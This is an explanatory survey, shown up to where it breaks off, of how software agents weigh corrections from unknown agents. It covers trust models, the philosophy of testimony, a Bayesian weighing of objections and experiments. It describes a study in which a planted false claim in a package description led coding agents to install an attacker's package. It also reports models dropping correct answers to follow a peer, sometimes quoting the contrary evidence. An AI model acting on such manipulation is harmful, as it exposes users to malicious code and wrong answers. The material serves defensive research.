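# Acting on corrections from unfamiliar agents: trust without direct history in multi-agent systems

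## Corrections from parties an agent has never dealt with

Software agents that act on a person's behalf now often work alongside other agents, and they sometimes receive corrections, which are messages in which the sender claims that an answer, plan or action is wrong and usually proposes a replacement. For example, a coding agent, which writes and runs code for its user, may be about to install a package, a bundle of code that someone else publishes and maintains. An agent it has never dealt with writes that the package is abandoned and names another to install instead. The coding agent is the receiver of the correction, and the other agent is the corrector. The corrector is also a stranger, because the two have no past dealings.

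The agent receiving the correction may well be wrong. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists the parts of a dependency decision: whether to use outside code at all, which package and version to take, whether something already in the project would do, and how to write the choice into the project's manifest file. Earlier studies it cites found these decisions error-prone, especially when engineers hand them to coding agents.

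### Agents, and why strangers write to them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that other software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the tools it has, the result returns to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. A message from another agent usually enters the loop as more text, which the model uses to plan its next step.

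*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-agent system" to mean several AI systems that interact and adapt to one another. A company can run one entirely in-house, and early agents mostly operated inside a single application. The application's owner then controlled the model, prompts, tools and permissions, and decided in advance which components to trust (*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, 2026). An agent encounters strangers when the system is open. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) calls a multi-agent system open if agents can join and leave at any time and belong to owners with different aims. It concludes that these agents are likely to be unreliable and self-interested, that none can know everything about its surroundings, and that no central authority controls them all.

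That description was partly a forecast in 2004, but protocols for the purpose now exist. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes one of them, Google's Agent-to-Agent, as a way for agents of different organisations to discover one another through published skill descriptions and exchange messages securely. In an open system, a correction may come from an agent that ran into the dead package while working on another project, or from the publisher of a rival package, who gains from sending the same warning.

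Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested something close to the dishonest version. They built 72 pairs of competing packages, added one false sentence about the rival to one package's description in each pair, and had an agent choose between the two. In their example, the sentence said that poolwarden was the maintained successor to connreef, which it described as frozen. The agent chose poolwarden, even though the registry listed a release of connreef that was fourteen months newer and sixty-nine times as many weekly downloads. In a pilot with eight model releases, the false sentence's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across releases. The test doesn't exactly match the coding agent's case, because the sentence was in a package description and wasn't addressed to the agent. But both involve a plain factual claim, with no hidden instruction, from a party the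 agent has no history with.

### Conduct seen at first hand and conduct seen in a record

In this literature, trust is an estimate. Huynh and colleagues define it as one agent's subjective probability that another will perform an action, assessed before the first agent can monitor that action and when it affects the first agent's own action. PosoMAS's reference page *Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* gives a definition by Mui and colleagues that bases the estimate on the two agents' past encounters.

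Trust-by-exposure is a slightly wider notion, and the name is a descriptive label rather than an established term. It means basing trust in a party on how one has seen it behave, either in one's own dealings with it or, where there are none, in a record. The coding agent has never dealt with the stranger, so the question is whether a record of the stranger's conduct towards others can substitute for the agent's own experience.

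The coding agent could have three kinds of evidence about the corrector, illustrated here with invented figures. If it received twenty warnings from the corrector last year, checked each one, and found that eighteen held up, it has direct history, meaning its own past dealings with outcomes it saw. If other agents rate the corrector's warnings at 4.6 out of 5, that is reputation, a judgement of a party that combines what others report or score about it. The coding agent saw none of the cases behind the score, and the raters may all be one operator posing as many independent parties, which is called a Sybil attack. The third kind is a conformity record, a checkable log of whether a party's past acts kept to stated rules or commitments. For example, the corrector might have promised to attach the maintainer's own notice to every warning, and a log that anyone can check might show that it did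 so 300 times out of 312. This record shows what the corrector did rather than what others think of it, but it covers only that commitment. The corrector could attach a notice every time and still misread half of them.

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt note in *Certified Reputation* (2006) that trust models based on direct experience often perform poorly until an agent has interacted enough with a given partner, and that witness reports depend on self-interested agents being willing to share what they saw. They propose that an unfamiliar agent carry references from its earlier partners, much as a job applicant does. They had already warned in their 2004 paper that an agent will present only its best ratings, so the references probably overstate how well it behaves.

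*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on reputation. A language-model agent consists of a model, prompt, memory and tools, and its owner can change any of them while keeping the name. Past conduct under that name may therefore predict little about the next message. The same problem applies to direct history. If eighteen of an agent's twenty warnings last year were sound, they came from whatever model ran under that name then, which may since have been replaced. Reputation and direct history are both imperfect guides, but either can still be useful.

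### Four questions inside one message

The warning about the package raises four questions that are easy to confuse: who sent it, whether the sender is usually reliable, whether this warning is true, and whether it is safe to act on.

Cryptography is best at establishing identity. A valid signature can show that a message came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody altered it on the way. It can also support a claim's provenance, the record of where the claim came from and how it reached the receiver. Hu and Rong state that what an agent asserts about itself remains unverified even when signed and fetched over a secure channel. Models do not reliably distinguish signed claims from verified ones. When Louck and colleagues attached a valid signature to the entry with the false sentence, the agent was still deceived in 69 of 72 cases, compared with 72 of 72 without a signature. In 36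 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

A receiver can also use a verified name to check what Louck and colleagues call standing, which is whether a party's identity entitles it to make claims about a given subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor's package is frozen. The receiver can establish that the publisher lacks standing without finding out whether the competitor's package is frozen. Standing can serve as an admission rule, which decides whether a message counts as evidence at all before the receiver weighs it.

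A party's reliability varies by subject. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel on his necklace is not a diamond. The patient has good reason to accept the diagnosis but very little to accept the remark about the jewel. Likewise, an agent with an excellent record on security flaws may know nothing about which packages still have maintainers. In Hunter's formal model, the receiver first checks the source's expertise, then revises its beliefs using only the part of the report that falls within that expertise. How much weight to give a wholly unknown source is a separate calculation.

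A corrector's general reliability does not settle whether a particular correction is true, whether it comes from a trusted agent or a stranger. The word "abandoned" is also less definite than it looks. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) used twelve months without a release as a proxy for abandonment, and about 496,000 of some 801,000 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, met that criterion. The study did not try to separate abandoned packages from finished ones, on the ground that the problem is ill-defined. By the same criterion, poolwarden, the package the misled agent chose, would also count as abandoned at the time of connreef's latest release. A date in a registry is a useful check on a stranger's claim, but it does not show whether the maintainers intend to come back.

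Whether it is safe to act on a correction depends on the action as well as the claim. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out several task characteristics, of which two matter most here: verifiability, or how much work it takes to check an outcome, and reversibility, or how far one can undo the effects. An agent can easily check and undo the results if it tries the replacement in a throwaway copy of the project, runs the tests and deletes the copy, but not if it installs the replacement on a live system that holds payment keys. *WebAgents* (2026), a design for running agent programs from many publishers, similarly separates permission from identity. A signed statement of an agent's capabilities does not give its program permission to run; the receiving software still verifies the download, evaluates who issued it and asks for local consent.

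A correction can be true and still be unsafe to act on. The stranger's message contains two claims, that the old package is dead and that the new one is fit to use, and the first may be true even if the new package is malicious. Something similar happened to the npm package event-stream in 2018. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024), its maintenance passed to a developer whom nobody knew to be malicious, and who then added code for stealing cryptocurrency. The warning may also be false and the replacement perfectly good, in which case acting on it wastes a little time.

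### Two meanings of "conformity"

Two bodies of work use the word "conformity" for different things. In research on language models, it mostly means going along with a majority. That research follows Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people gave way to a unanimous and plainly wrong group on about 32% of the critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recreates the experiment for models by showing them seven earlier participants who all chose the same wrong letter. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked a model the same question many times and compared the spread of answers before and after it saw a manufactured consensus. They found that frontier models also conform, so the effect is not limited to small or old models.

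"Conformity" can mean keeping to a rule or standard, as it does in engineering, or changing one's answer because peers disagree. *WebAgents* uses "conformance" in roughly the first sense when it calls for shared standards across agent ecosystems. The difference matters to an agent receiving a correction, because a party that reliably keeps to its stated rules may be worth listening to, while one that changes its answer whenever others disagree adds little to what those others have already said. "Yielding" is a plainer word for the second behavior, and using it leaves "conformity" free to mean rule-keeping.

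### Two ways of being wrong

A model is sometimes right to yield, so how often it yields is a poor measure of its judgement. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measure harmful and beneficial revisions separately. Let *t* be the right answer, *a*₀ the model's first answer and *a*₁ its final one. The harmful revision rate, P(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*), is the share of initially right answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The beneficial revision rate, P(*a*₁ = *t* | *a*₀ ≠ *t*), is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects.

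In their experiment a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. With the peers split, harmful revision stood at 15.6%, and it rose to 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Beneficial revision rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six were right. The gap comes with two qualifications that the authors themselves make. The peers gave bare answers without reasons, and the questions a model had missed at first were probably harder than those it had got right. The results for the four models, all small ones with openly available weights, bring out something the averages hide:

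| Model | Right answers given up when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers put right when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns. Gemma was the hardest to mislead and also the hardest to correct, while Qwen accepted nearly any answer from a unanimous group, right or wrong. The models differed mainly in how readily they changed their answers, and none had much ability to tell a sound correction from an unsound one from the peers' answers alone.

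For the coding agent, the harmful error is dropping a good package because an unfamiliar party claimed something was wrong with it. Louck and colleagues measured this by recording which package the agent passed to its installation tool. An open-weight model, gpt-oss:120b, passed the attacker's package in 58 of 72 cases, Claude Opus 5 in 43, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's result is encouraging, but every planted claim in the test was false, so the test cannot show whether GPT-5.5 would have acted on a true one.

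Ignoring a true warning can also do harm, which is easier to overlook because nothing happens at the moment of the mistake. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* reports research that found abandonment was common among widely used npm packages and left hundreds of thousands of projects directly exposed. Most of those projects never removed or replaced the abandoned package. They were more likely to remove it if someone had publicly announced the abandonment, which suggests that warnings do some good. An unmaintained package can become a serious security risk. The catalogue's example is XZ Utils, a Linux compression tool whose original maintainer could no longer keep up with it and which was found to be compromised in March 2024.

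Refusing every correction from a stranger therefore avoids false corrections but also rejects true ones. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes a strict version of this policy, in which a robot distrusts each incoming link by default. It begins to trust the link only when the lower end of a statistical confidence range, computed from its own observations of that link, rises above one half. This is a sensible way to start for robots that keep observing one another, because evidence accumulates and an honest neighbour can become trusted. The coding agent has only a single message and an installation to finish, so under the same rule it would always reject the warning, even when the package really is dead.

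## How much weight an unknown party's correction deserves

Philosophers have long debated whether a hearer may believe a stranger's testimony without evidence that the stranger is reliable. "Testimony" here covers anything one person tells another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker's word is reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default unless the hearer has a defeater, which is evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. The camps disagree about what to do when the hearer has no evidence about the speaker either way, which is roughly the coding agent's position when a stranger writes that its package is abandoned.

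### Reasons first or trust first

The demand for reasons goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* that all confidence in witnesses comes from experience. People have found that reports usually match the facts, and they trust new reports to that extent. He says they should trust a report less when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. When someone reports a miracle, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and he rejects the less probable explanation.

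In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) asks only whether a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement, which even a habitual liar can be. The speaker must be both sincere and competent, and a speaker is competent on a point if it would be true whenever they sincerely asserted it. Fricker doesn't require proof that people in general tell the truth. She thinks nobody could supply it, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting others.

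Fricker holds that a hearer must stay alert for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Without such signs, the hearer may assume that the speaker is sincere, and that they are competent on everyday matters such as their own name or what they ate for breakfast. On topics where people are often wrong, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Whether a software package still has maintainers is surely one of those topics.

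In *The Philosophy of Reid*, an edition of his *Inquiry*, Thomas Reid argues that people believe what they perceive by instinct rather than reasoning, and that all reasoning has to start from first principles that nature supplies. He took a similar view of testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker doesn't deserve trust.

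The Encyclopedia lists C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge among the modern defenders of default acceptance. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody could gather the evidence reductionism demands, at least in the version that requires testimony in general to be reliable. A person would have to check far more facts than anyone has time for, and would have to rely on other people's word to check them. Burge holds that a hearer is entitled to believe testimony unless there is counterevidence. In *Wiser Together*, Jarczewski (2025) traces this position to a 1993 paper.

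Each camp has a case that seems to support it. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. A reader who believes an anonymous blog post just because nothing counts against it seems gullible. The stranger's warning about the package looks more like the blog post, because the coding agent didn't ask for it and the sender chose when to send it, whom to send it to and what to claim. The traveller chose whom to ask, and few passers-by have any reason to lie about a hotel.

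### What hostile senders do to each view

Fricker relies on the observation that few people are expert deceivers and that insincerity usually shows in a speaker's manner. A message from an agent has no tone of voice, and the agent's operator can have a language model rewrite it until nothing looks suspicious. Watching the speaker may not work well among humans either. Kourken Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses the psychology of deception detection to argue that monitoring speakers is about as reliable as trusting them blindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites empirical work that supports the opposite view, so the question is not settled.

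Fricker is more convincing when she says that a hearer should try to explain why the speaker made the assertion, and that a good explanation is a better guide than the speaker's past accuracy alone. If a rival publisher sent the warning, its commercial interest would explain the warning whether or not the old package is dead. The receiver can sometimes discover such an interest without judging the sender's manner.

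Hume bases trust in testimony on our experience that people tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. If an agent's operator can drop its name at any time, a receiver has little reason to expect either from it, so long experience with human witnesses is a poor guide to whether to trust it. Hume's method still applies, but the receiver would need experience of how often warnings from unknown agents have proved correct.

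Default acceptance is harder to defend. Suppose a fifth of the strangers who might write to the coding agent are hostile. If that general fact counts as a defeater, it defeats every stranger's word and the default never applies. If only evidence about the particular sender counts, the agent must believe any liar it has no evidence against. A defender could say that the agent should keep looking for defeaters, but Fricker replies that a hearer who must always do so is already assessing the speaker, which is what her own view requires.

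Some philosophers take a hybrid position, on which the hearer needs only weak reasons to believe the speaker, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. That may be a good account of when a belief is justified, but it is less useful to a receiver deciding whether to accept a correction, because the receiver cannot observe the speaker's actual reliability.

Corrections also differ from most of the examples in this debate, in which the listener, like the traveller who doesn't know where her hotel is, starts with no opinion. The coding agent has already chosen a package, and any reasons it had for the choice are evidence against the correction. Fricker calls the clash between a trustworthy speaker's word and strong contrary evidence a "Humean collision". Every correction involves some such collision, though the contrary evidence may be weak.

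Conor Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, treats the two positions as rules for changing one's beliefs and asks how reliable they are in a given setting. In his models of scientific communities, their reliability depends heavily on who talks to whom and how often messages get garbled. Jarczewski similarly argues that any single default level of trust would be too high for some speakers and too low for others. If they are right, a receiver should weigh a correction by facts about its setting instead of adopting either rule everywhere.

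### Calculating the weight of one objection

Bayes' rule does this. It converts the probability of a claim before some evidence arrives into its probability afterwards. The receiver needs three numbers: *p*, the probability that its answer is right before anyone objects; *d*, the probability that the corrector objects if the answer is wrong; and *f*, the probability that the corrector objects if the answer is right. The probability *e* that the answer is wrong, given an objection, is then

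*e* = (1 − *p*)*d* / [(1 − *p*)*d* + *pf*]

The numerator is the share of all cases in which the receiver is wrong and the corrector objects, and the denominator is the share in which the corrector objects, whether or not the receiver is wrong.

In a hypothetical case, the receiver makes the right decision 80% of the time, and an honest corrector objects to 70% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. Over 1,000 decisions, the corrector objects to 140 of the 200 wrong ones and 80 of the 800 right ones. A decision that draws an objection therefore has about a 64% chance of being wrong (140/220).

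The same calculation in odds shows what the corrector contributes. Before the objection, the odds of error are 1 to 4. The objection multiplies them by *d*/*f*, which is 7 here, giving 7 to 4. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, is the weight of the objection. A corrector that objects to everything has a ratio of 1, so its objections carry no weight, even though it catches every mistake. Hume's comparison has much the same form, with *pf* corresponding to the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken and (1 − *p*)*d* to the chance that the reported event happened.

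Now let one stranger in five be hostile and try to push the receiver off good answers. Hostile strangers object to 10% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. The receiver can't tell which kind of stranger it has met, so it has to use averages:

*d* = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

*f* = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio falls from 7 to about 2.2, and the probability of error after an objection falls to 36%. Hostile strangers are a fifth of the population here, but they send 46% of the objections because they object much more often.

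If just 8% of strangers are hostile, a stranger's objection no longer makes it more likely than not that the receiver was wrong. At 43%, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the objection carries no information. Above that, an objection is mild evidence that the receiver was right.

How sure the receiver was beforehand matters as much as who is objecting:

| Chance the receiver was right before the objection | Chance of error after it, all strangers honest | Chance of error after it, one in five hostile |
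|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27% | 11% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 60% | 82% | 60% |

Applying the formula is easier than finding its inputs. A receiver with no direct history of a stranger has not observed its *d* or *f*, and nobody publishes the share of hostile agents on a network. The receiver has to estimate these figures from other evidence, perhaps from how earlier strangers' warnings turned out. The calculation also assumes that every stranger looks at every decision and writes at most once. A hostile party that writes a hundred times accounts for a larger share of the messages than of the parties, and the receiver needs the share of messages that come from hostile parties.

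Another simplification is that a warranted objection also names the right replacement. If only 80% of warranted objections did, accepting an honest corrector's replacement would give a right answer 51% of the time instead of 64%. The gap could be much wider with a hostile sender, who can attach a malicious replacement to a true warning. The stranger's choice is therefore at most as likely to be right as the receiver's choice is to be wrong.

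### When to act and when to pay for a check

According to a passage in the Gifford Lectures, people grow more cautious when an important question depends on someone's testimony or when the speaker gains by being believed. A speaker that gains by being believed objects to right answers more often, which raises *f* and lowers the weight of its objection. The importance of the question does not affect whether the objection is true, but it does affect how sure the receiver should be before acting.

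Let *H* be the loss from a harmful revision and *M* the loss from a missed correction, in which the receiver keeps a wrong answer. Accepting the correction has an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*H*, and refusing it has an expected loss of *eM*. Accepting is better when

*e* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

If the losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. The receiver should accept the correction when all strangers are honest, since it is then 64% likely to be wrong, and refuse it when a fifth are hostile. The coding agent's losses are probably unequal. If installing a bad replacement on a live system means a loss of 100 and staying with a dead package means a loss of 20, the threshold rises to 83%. The agent should then refuse in both cases, even though it is 64% likely to be wrong when all strangers are honest.

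The threshold is lower if the agent installs the replacement in a throwaway copy of the project. The loss from a mistake might then be 5 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold to 20%, and trying the replacement makes sense even if a fifth of strangers are hostile.

Refusing and accepting aren't the only choices. The agent could pay a cost *c* to find out whether the correction is sound, by reading the project's own announcements, for example, and inspecting the replacement's code. If the check always gives the right verdict, the agent loses only *c*. Checking is then the best choice whenever *c* is smaller than both (1 − *e*)*H* and *eM*. With losses of 100 and 20 and a check that costs 5, the expected losses are:

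| Situation | Accept | Refuse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection, all strangers honest | 36.4 | 12.7 | 5 |
| Objection, one in five hostile | 64.2 | 7.2 | 5 |

Before any objection arrives, the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 4 from carrying on. Checking means a certain loss of 5, so it isn't worthwhile. Even when a fifth of strangers are hostile, a stranger's objection raises the expected loss from carrying on to 7.2, which makes checking worthwhile. An objection can therefore justify a check even when it is far too weak to act on. With these figures, that holds until about a third of strangers are hostile. Past that point, the agent should ignore strangers' objections without checking, which also saves it from checking large numbers of false ones.

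Real checks make mistakes, and it matters a great deal whether they approve bad replacements or reject sound corrections. If a check gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, whichever verdict is right, and a fifth of strangers are hostile, its mistakes alone cause an average loss of 7.1. The agent would lose almost exactly that much by refusing outright, so the check would be nearly worthless even if running it added no further loss. Most of the 7.1 comes from approving bad replacements. A check that approves a bad replacement only one time in a hundred, but still rejects one sound correction in ten, lowers the total loss to 6.4, including the loss of 5 from running the check.

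### Filtering corrections by knowing when one was right

So far the receiver has used the same prior for every decision. If it could tell which of its answers were right, it could keep those and accept corrections to the rest, whoever sent them. Yibo Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why this is hard for language models.

The argument covers only cases in which a model changed its answer. A change was harmful if the original answer was right, and Hu counts every other change as beneficial. Sorting changes into harmful and beneficial is therefore the same task as sorting the original answers into right and wrong, so a filter can't do one better than the other. Hu calls this limit "the wall". The definition of "beneficial" includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which is the same simplification as in the calculation above.

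In one of Hu's examples, the model Qwen2.5-7B explains why an ice cube melts in a girl's hand. It correctly answers that heat moves from the hand to the ice, but it switches to the reverse answer when shown that three peers all chose it. To block the switch, a filter would have to work out correctly which way the heat moves, which is the question the model started with.

The identity is elementary, as Hu says, and doesn't by itself show that filtering fails, because a model that always knew whether it was right could filter perfectly. So Hu measured how well models know this. Models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For each answer, Hu recorded signals that a working system could read without the answer key, such as the model's stated confidence from 1 to 10 and the probabilities it gave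 to the possible answers. Hu then measured how well the best signal separated right answers from wrong ones.

The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the signal scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal with no information gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The results ranged from 0.64 for Mistral on TruthfulQA to 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, across six model families and with 200 questions for each combination of model and question set.

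These numbers are easier to judge as error rates. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, as Hu assumes in a related simulation, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 and a balanced threshold would block about 81% of harmful revisions and 19% of beneficial ones. At 0.64, it would block 60% of the harmful ones and 40% of the beneficial ones. The better filter would be well worth using in some settings, depending on how common each kind of revision is and how serious each kind of error is. Hu leaves cases where one error is more serious than the other to future work.

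Other signals did no better. A filter Hu tuned to catch 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Combining several signals lowered the average AUROC slightly. Hu also trained a classifier on the reasons Qwen2.5-7B wrote for 452 of its revisions, but the classifier scored 0.46, no better than chance. A receiver's stated reasons for accepting a correction may therefore be little help in judging whether the correction should have been accepted.

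In another experiment, Hu altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, along a direction associated with correct answers. Changes within the normal range either had no effect or altered how often the models revised their answers, with harmful and beneficial revisions rising and falling together. Qu, Fu and Hu found a similar pattern in their four models without altering activations, as the models that resisted bad corrections also resisted good ones.

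The 0.89 figure may not be a fixed ceiling. The measured values are lower bounds, because Hu may not have tried the best signal. All the models had openly available weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. Size alone didn't help much within that range, though. Models in the Qwen2.5 series improved up to about 7 billion parameters and then levelled off at around 0.73 to 0.83, with the largest reaching 0.81 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

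The argument also doesn't quite match the measurement. The identity holds for the answers a model changed, but Hu measured self-knowledge over all the model's answers, and the two groups can differ. In one of eight comparisons, Gemma on ARC-Challenge, signals separated harmful from beneficial revisions better (0.86) than they separated right from wrong answers overall (0.72). That comparison includes only 35 revisions, so the difference could well be chance.

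### Whether outside evidence escapes the limit

Hu built every panel of peers to disagree with the model. The model saw no arguments or evidence from the peers, only how many had chosen each answer and sometimes their average confidence. In the notation used above, *d* and *f* were both 1, so disagreement alone had a likelihood ratio of 1. The model had little to go on except its own sense of whether it had been right. A corrector that objects mainly to wrong answers provides information that these panels did not, and so does one that points to a dated notice from the old package's maintainers.

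The identity still holds when the receiver has outside evidence. A receiver that looks up the maintainers' notice still has to decide whether its original choice was right, but it has more information to decide with, and the measured range of 0.64 to 0.89 applies only to signals drawn from the model itself. Hu reaches the same conclusion and recommends giving the group a real source of information about the answer, such as a search tool, a program that verifies results, or a fresh derivation of the problem. The paper doesn't test how much this helps, since it leaves settings with tools and retrieval to future work.

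Hu asked a model to commit in advance to what would justify changing its answer. Of 76 harmful revisions, about 37% broke the model's own commitment, so a system could have flagged them. This was a single run with one model, and a model from the same family judged the violations, so Hu treats the figure as preliminary. The coding agent could likewise decide, before reading any messages, to replace a package only if the maintainers' own page announces the end of the project.

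Evidence is harder for a stranger to control when the agent finds it independently, such as in a registry entry or on a maintainers' page. If the agent follows a link in the stranger's message, a hostile stranger chooses what it finds and may have written the page as well. Such a check might work well for honest senders but approve nearly every bad replacement from hostile ones. With a fifth of strangers hostile, about 69% of the unwarranted objections in the example come from hostile senders, so the check could approve more than two-thirds of the bad replacements it is used on. In the earlier calculation, approving even one in ten was enough to make checking nearly worthless.

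## What language-model agents do when an unknown peer corrects them

How much weight an objection should get depends on how often the corrector objects to right answers and to wrong ones. A language model rarely has that information about a stranger. In experiments, models respond to other cues, such as how many peers agree and whether a message states a definite answer. Most of these experiments use quizzes, reading questions or games, so they are only indirect evidence about the coding agent's case.

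### Agreement, titles and doubt among six strangers

In their six-peer experiment, Qu and colleagues told the models only that "other people" had answered the same question. Each peer had just a first name and one line of text, such as "I would go with (B)", so the models had no history with any of them.

Harmful and beneficial revision rates do not count changes from one wrong answer to another. When a model started with a wrong answer and all six peers agreed on a wrong one, it switched to theirs in 56.8% of cases. Models switched from one wrong answer to another in only 20.7% of cases when the peers were split, and in 19.9% when all six peers were right. Peers that agree on a wrong answer can therefore lead agents that made different mistakes to adopt the same one.

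The finding that models are easier to mislead than to correct partly reflects the split panels used as the baseline, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Because these panels already leaned towards the right answer, harmful revision had more room to rise than beneficial revision did. Comparing the two unanimous panels directly gives a smaller gap, of about 11 percentage points.

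Giving one peer a title, such as "team leader" or "research director", affected models less than agreement among peers did. In split panels, a title raised harmful revision by 5 percentage points and lowered beneficial revision by about 2. Qu and colleagues also set titled peers against untitled ones. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to their side rose by about 30 percentage points when the titled peers were right and 28 when they were wrong. However, the titled side also grew from a minority to a majority, so this test can't separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers. The first result alone is concerning, because a hostile unknown agent can claim any title.

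Even when no peer disagreed and all six said they were unsure, the models changed 25.3% of their answers, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B. Some apparent yielding may therefore just be a tendency to answer differently when asked twice. These small models date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current frontier models.

### Following a peer against the evidence

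A model that has only the question has some reason to follow six peers. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the receiving agent the passages or database descriptions it needed. Another agent drafted an answer with its reasoning, and the receiver read the draft and gave a final answer. The researchers compared the receiver's answers to the same questions with and without the draft.

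The tests covered five receivers, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on five sets of tasks. A question counted as solvable if the receiver got it right without the draft in at least two of three attempts. With the draft, receivers answered 297 of 2,667 solvable questions incorrectly, or 11.1%. The highest error rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries.

The average understates the effect of a wrong draft, because it includes questions on which the draft was right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, GPT-4o-mini received 100 wrong drafts. It copied the error 61 times, including 23 times when it could have answered correctly alone. It ignored the error and answered correctly 37 times. So it got more than a third of the questions it could have answered correctly wrong.

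Of 82 lost answers the researchers examined, 77 matched the specific wrong answer in the draft, so the receivers weren't simply confused by extra text. The researchers also rewrote drafts to reverse their conclusions while leaving the receiver's evidence unchanged. Changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of receiver and question set they tried.

Sometimes a much smaller edit was enough. The researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the rest of the reasoning still supported the right answer. On one set of multi-step questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 12 of 48 right answers, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 13 of 51, and Kimi K2.6 lost 3 of 49. On database queries, the three models together lost 1 of 113.

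To study how receivers explained these decisions, Gong and colleagues collected 60 cases in which DeepSeek or Kimi had reasoned step by step and given up a right answer. In nearly all of them, the model cited the relevant evidence and still adopted the peer's answer.

When asked which of two film directors was from the US, DeepSeek cited passages that described Wayne Wang as Hong Kong-born and W. D. Richter as born in Connecticut. It remarked that its teammate "oddly picks" Wang, then chose Wang too, "for consistency". Another question asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages listed a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010, but after a peer answered 2005, DeepSeek quoted only the league win.

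In a third case, DeepSeek reinterpreted the question. Asked about the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind*, it had correctly named Laurence Olivier, who was married to Vivien Leigh. After a peer answered Rhett Butler, DeepSeek decided that the question was about the character's husband. The coding agent could make a similar mistake if it found a recent release of the supposedly dead package and then decided that "abandoned" must mean something other than having no releases.

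These explanations are imperfect evidence, since a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The pattern also comes from only two models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 wrote no substantial reasoning in 76% and 87% of their cases.

Relabelling the draft as "unverified tool output", or removing its source altogether, made no significant difference, so marking a stranger's message as unverified doesn't look like a dependable defence. Titles did affect Qu and colleagues' models, but the experiments differ. Qu's peers gave bare answers, so a title was one of the few things that distinguished them, whereas Gong's drafts contained arguments. A label that lowers a source's status may also work differently from one that raises it.

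### Why general instructions to think did not help

Qu and colleagues tried two common prompts. In one, they asked the model to think step by step before each answer. In the other, they asked it to reflect on the conversation after its second answer and change that answer if necessary. The table shows averages over panels with and without a titled peer.

| Prompt | Right answers given up when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers put right when all peers were right |
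|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Think step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflect afterwards | 41.2% | 33.4% |

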